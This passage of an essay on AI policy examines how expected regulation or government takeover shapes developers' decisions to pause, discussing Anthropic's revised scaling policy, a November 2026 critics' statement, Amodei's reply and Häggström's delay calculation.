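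An expected law can still make a company more or less likely to stop, depending on the kind of stop it is considering. Suppose a temporary pause would cost a developer $10 billion a year and it has $25 billion to spend. It can afford to pause until a law binds its rivals if it expects that law in two years, but not if it expects it in ten. Expecting a law soon therefore makes a pause more attractive, unless the developer fears that rivals will gain a lead which the law then preserves.

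The effect is reversed for a company deciding whether to close permanently. Suppose its managers would close only if staying open would add more than 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and each year of operation adds one point. They would close if they expected ten years without a law, but continue if they expected a law to remove the danger after two. This is the clearest way that expecting the state to act could increase accident risk, but it requires managers who would otherwise have closed a very valuable company. Companies probably face a choice between a longer and a shorter delay much more often.

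A company also influences whether the third premise comes true. It cannot convincingly defer to the government while lobbying for rules that would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The leaked draft therefore damages Anthropic's case more than the February revision does. The revision was consistent with Anthropic's view that only governments can restrain the whole industry, but the draft would have given the government only a weak power to do so.

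Anthropic's revised policy requires the company to describe what it has done to encourage appropriate regulation if it considers the risk from the industry's AI systems high but goes ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous too. Its board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report if the comparison with rivals plays a major role. This gives the company a reason to keep pressing for rules, but its requests could also become a formality.

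### The critics and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports the statement's central charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster.

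The number and variety of signatures show that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one faction, but they are not evidence about how the company tests its models. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because a developer that believes self-improving AI could escape human control needs to justify every month it spends building such a system, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are large. He also thinks a careful company can lead others to adopt better practices. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But this influence can also spread weaker standards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible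 Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why other companies should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

In the same essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise does not depend on rivals or any law, so on its face it goes further than the revised policy. But he names no test result that would trigger a stop, and the people who would have to change their minds own shares in the company.

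The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the sacrifice is too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would add up to a delay of only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to between 360 and 540. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whether or not others do the same. Anthropic would presumably reply that a longer wait would let less careful developers take the lead, but that does not explain why it chose 14 days. Anthropic could try 30 days and see whether it fell behind.

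On 7 December, Amodei also answered a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. A Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He admitted that the leaked draft's override of state law was too broad, but said that Anthropic would support the five measures in his essay and that this would soon become clear. The draft SAFE AI Act offers an early test, because its embedded evaluators and limits on capability growth resemble his proposals. Endorsing the bill, or asking only for changes that leave those provisions intact, would be stronger evidence than any essay that Anthropic wants to escape the race, while asking Congress to remove them would greatly strengthen the critics' case.

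### Expecting a halt or a takeover

Some people in the industry have expected the government to go beyond regulation and take charge of AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build advanced AI. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

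Expecting a government takeover can excuse present risk-taking more completely than expecting regulation does. A regulated developer remains responsible for its models, so it will have to deal with any faults it leaves in them now. A researcher who expects the government to take over before the most dangerous stage may assume that someone else will solve the hardest safety problems. She may even see speed as a public service if she wants her government to inherit a lead over China.

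How a possible government takeover affects shareholders' incentives depends on the compensation they expect. In the earlier worked example, a 50 percent chance that the government seizes the company next year without compensation halves its expected future profits and raises the risk it takes from 2 to 8 percent. If shareholders expect full compensation as long as the company survives, the risk stays at 2 percent.

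There is little evidence that AI companies act on the expectation of a government takeover. Aschenbrenner's forecast shows that at least one former insider took the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed its tests because of it. The possibility that the government will halt a model is a more immediate concern, especially for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that the government had already blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model in practice, without a formal procedure. Cimino defended the leaked draft's role for the courts by arguing that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse.

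The expectation of a halt therefore seems to have affected Anthropic's lobbying, but it is less clear whether it also made the company more careful. A developer that has lost access to its customers once has a good reason to hold back its next model until the safeguards are ready, which could explain Anthropic's pause in general releases. But Anthropic attributes the pause to its filters against misuse, and it could have paused even if it expected no government action.
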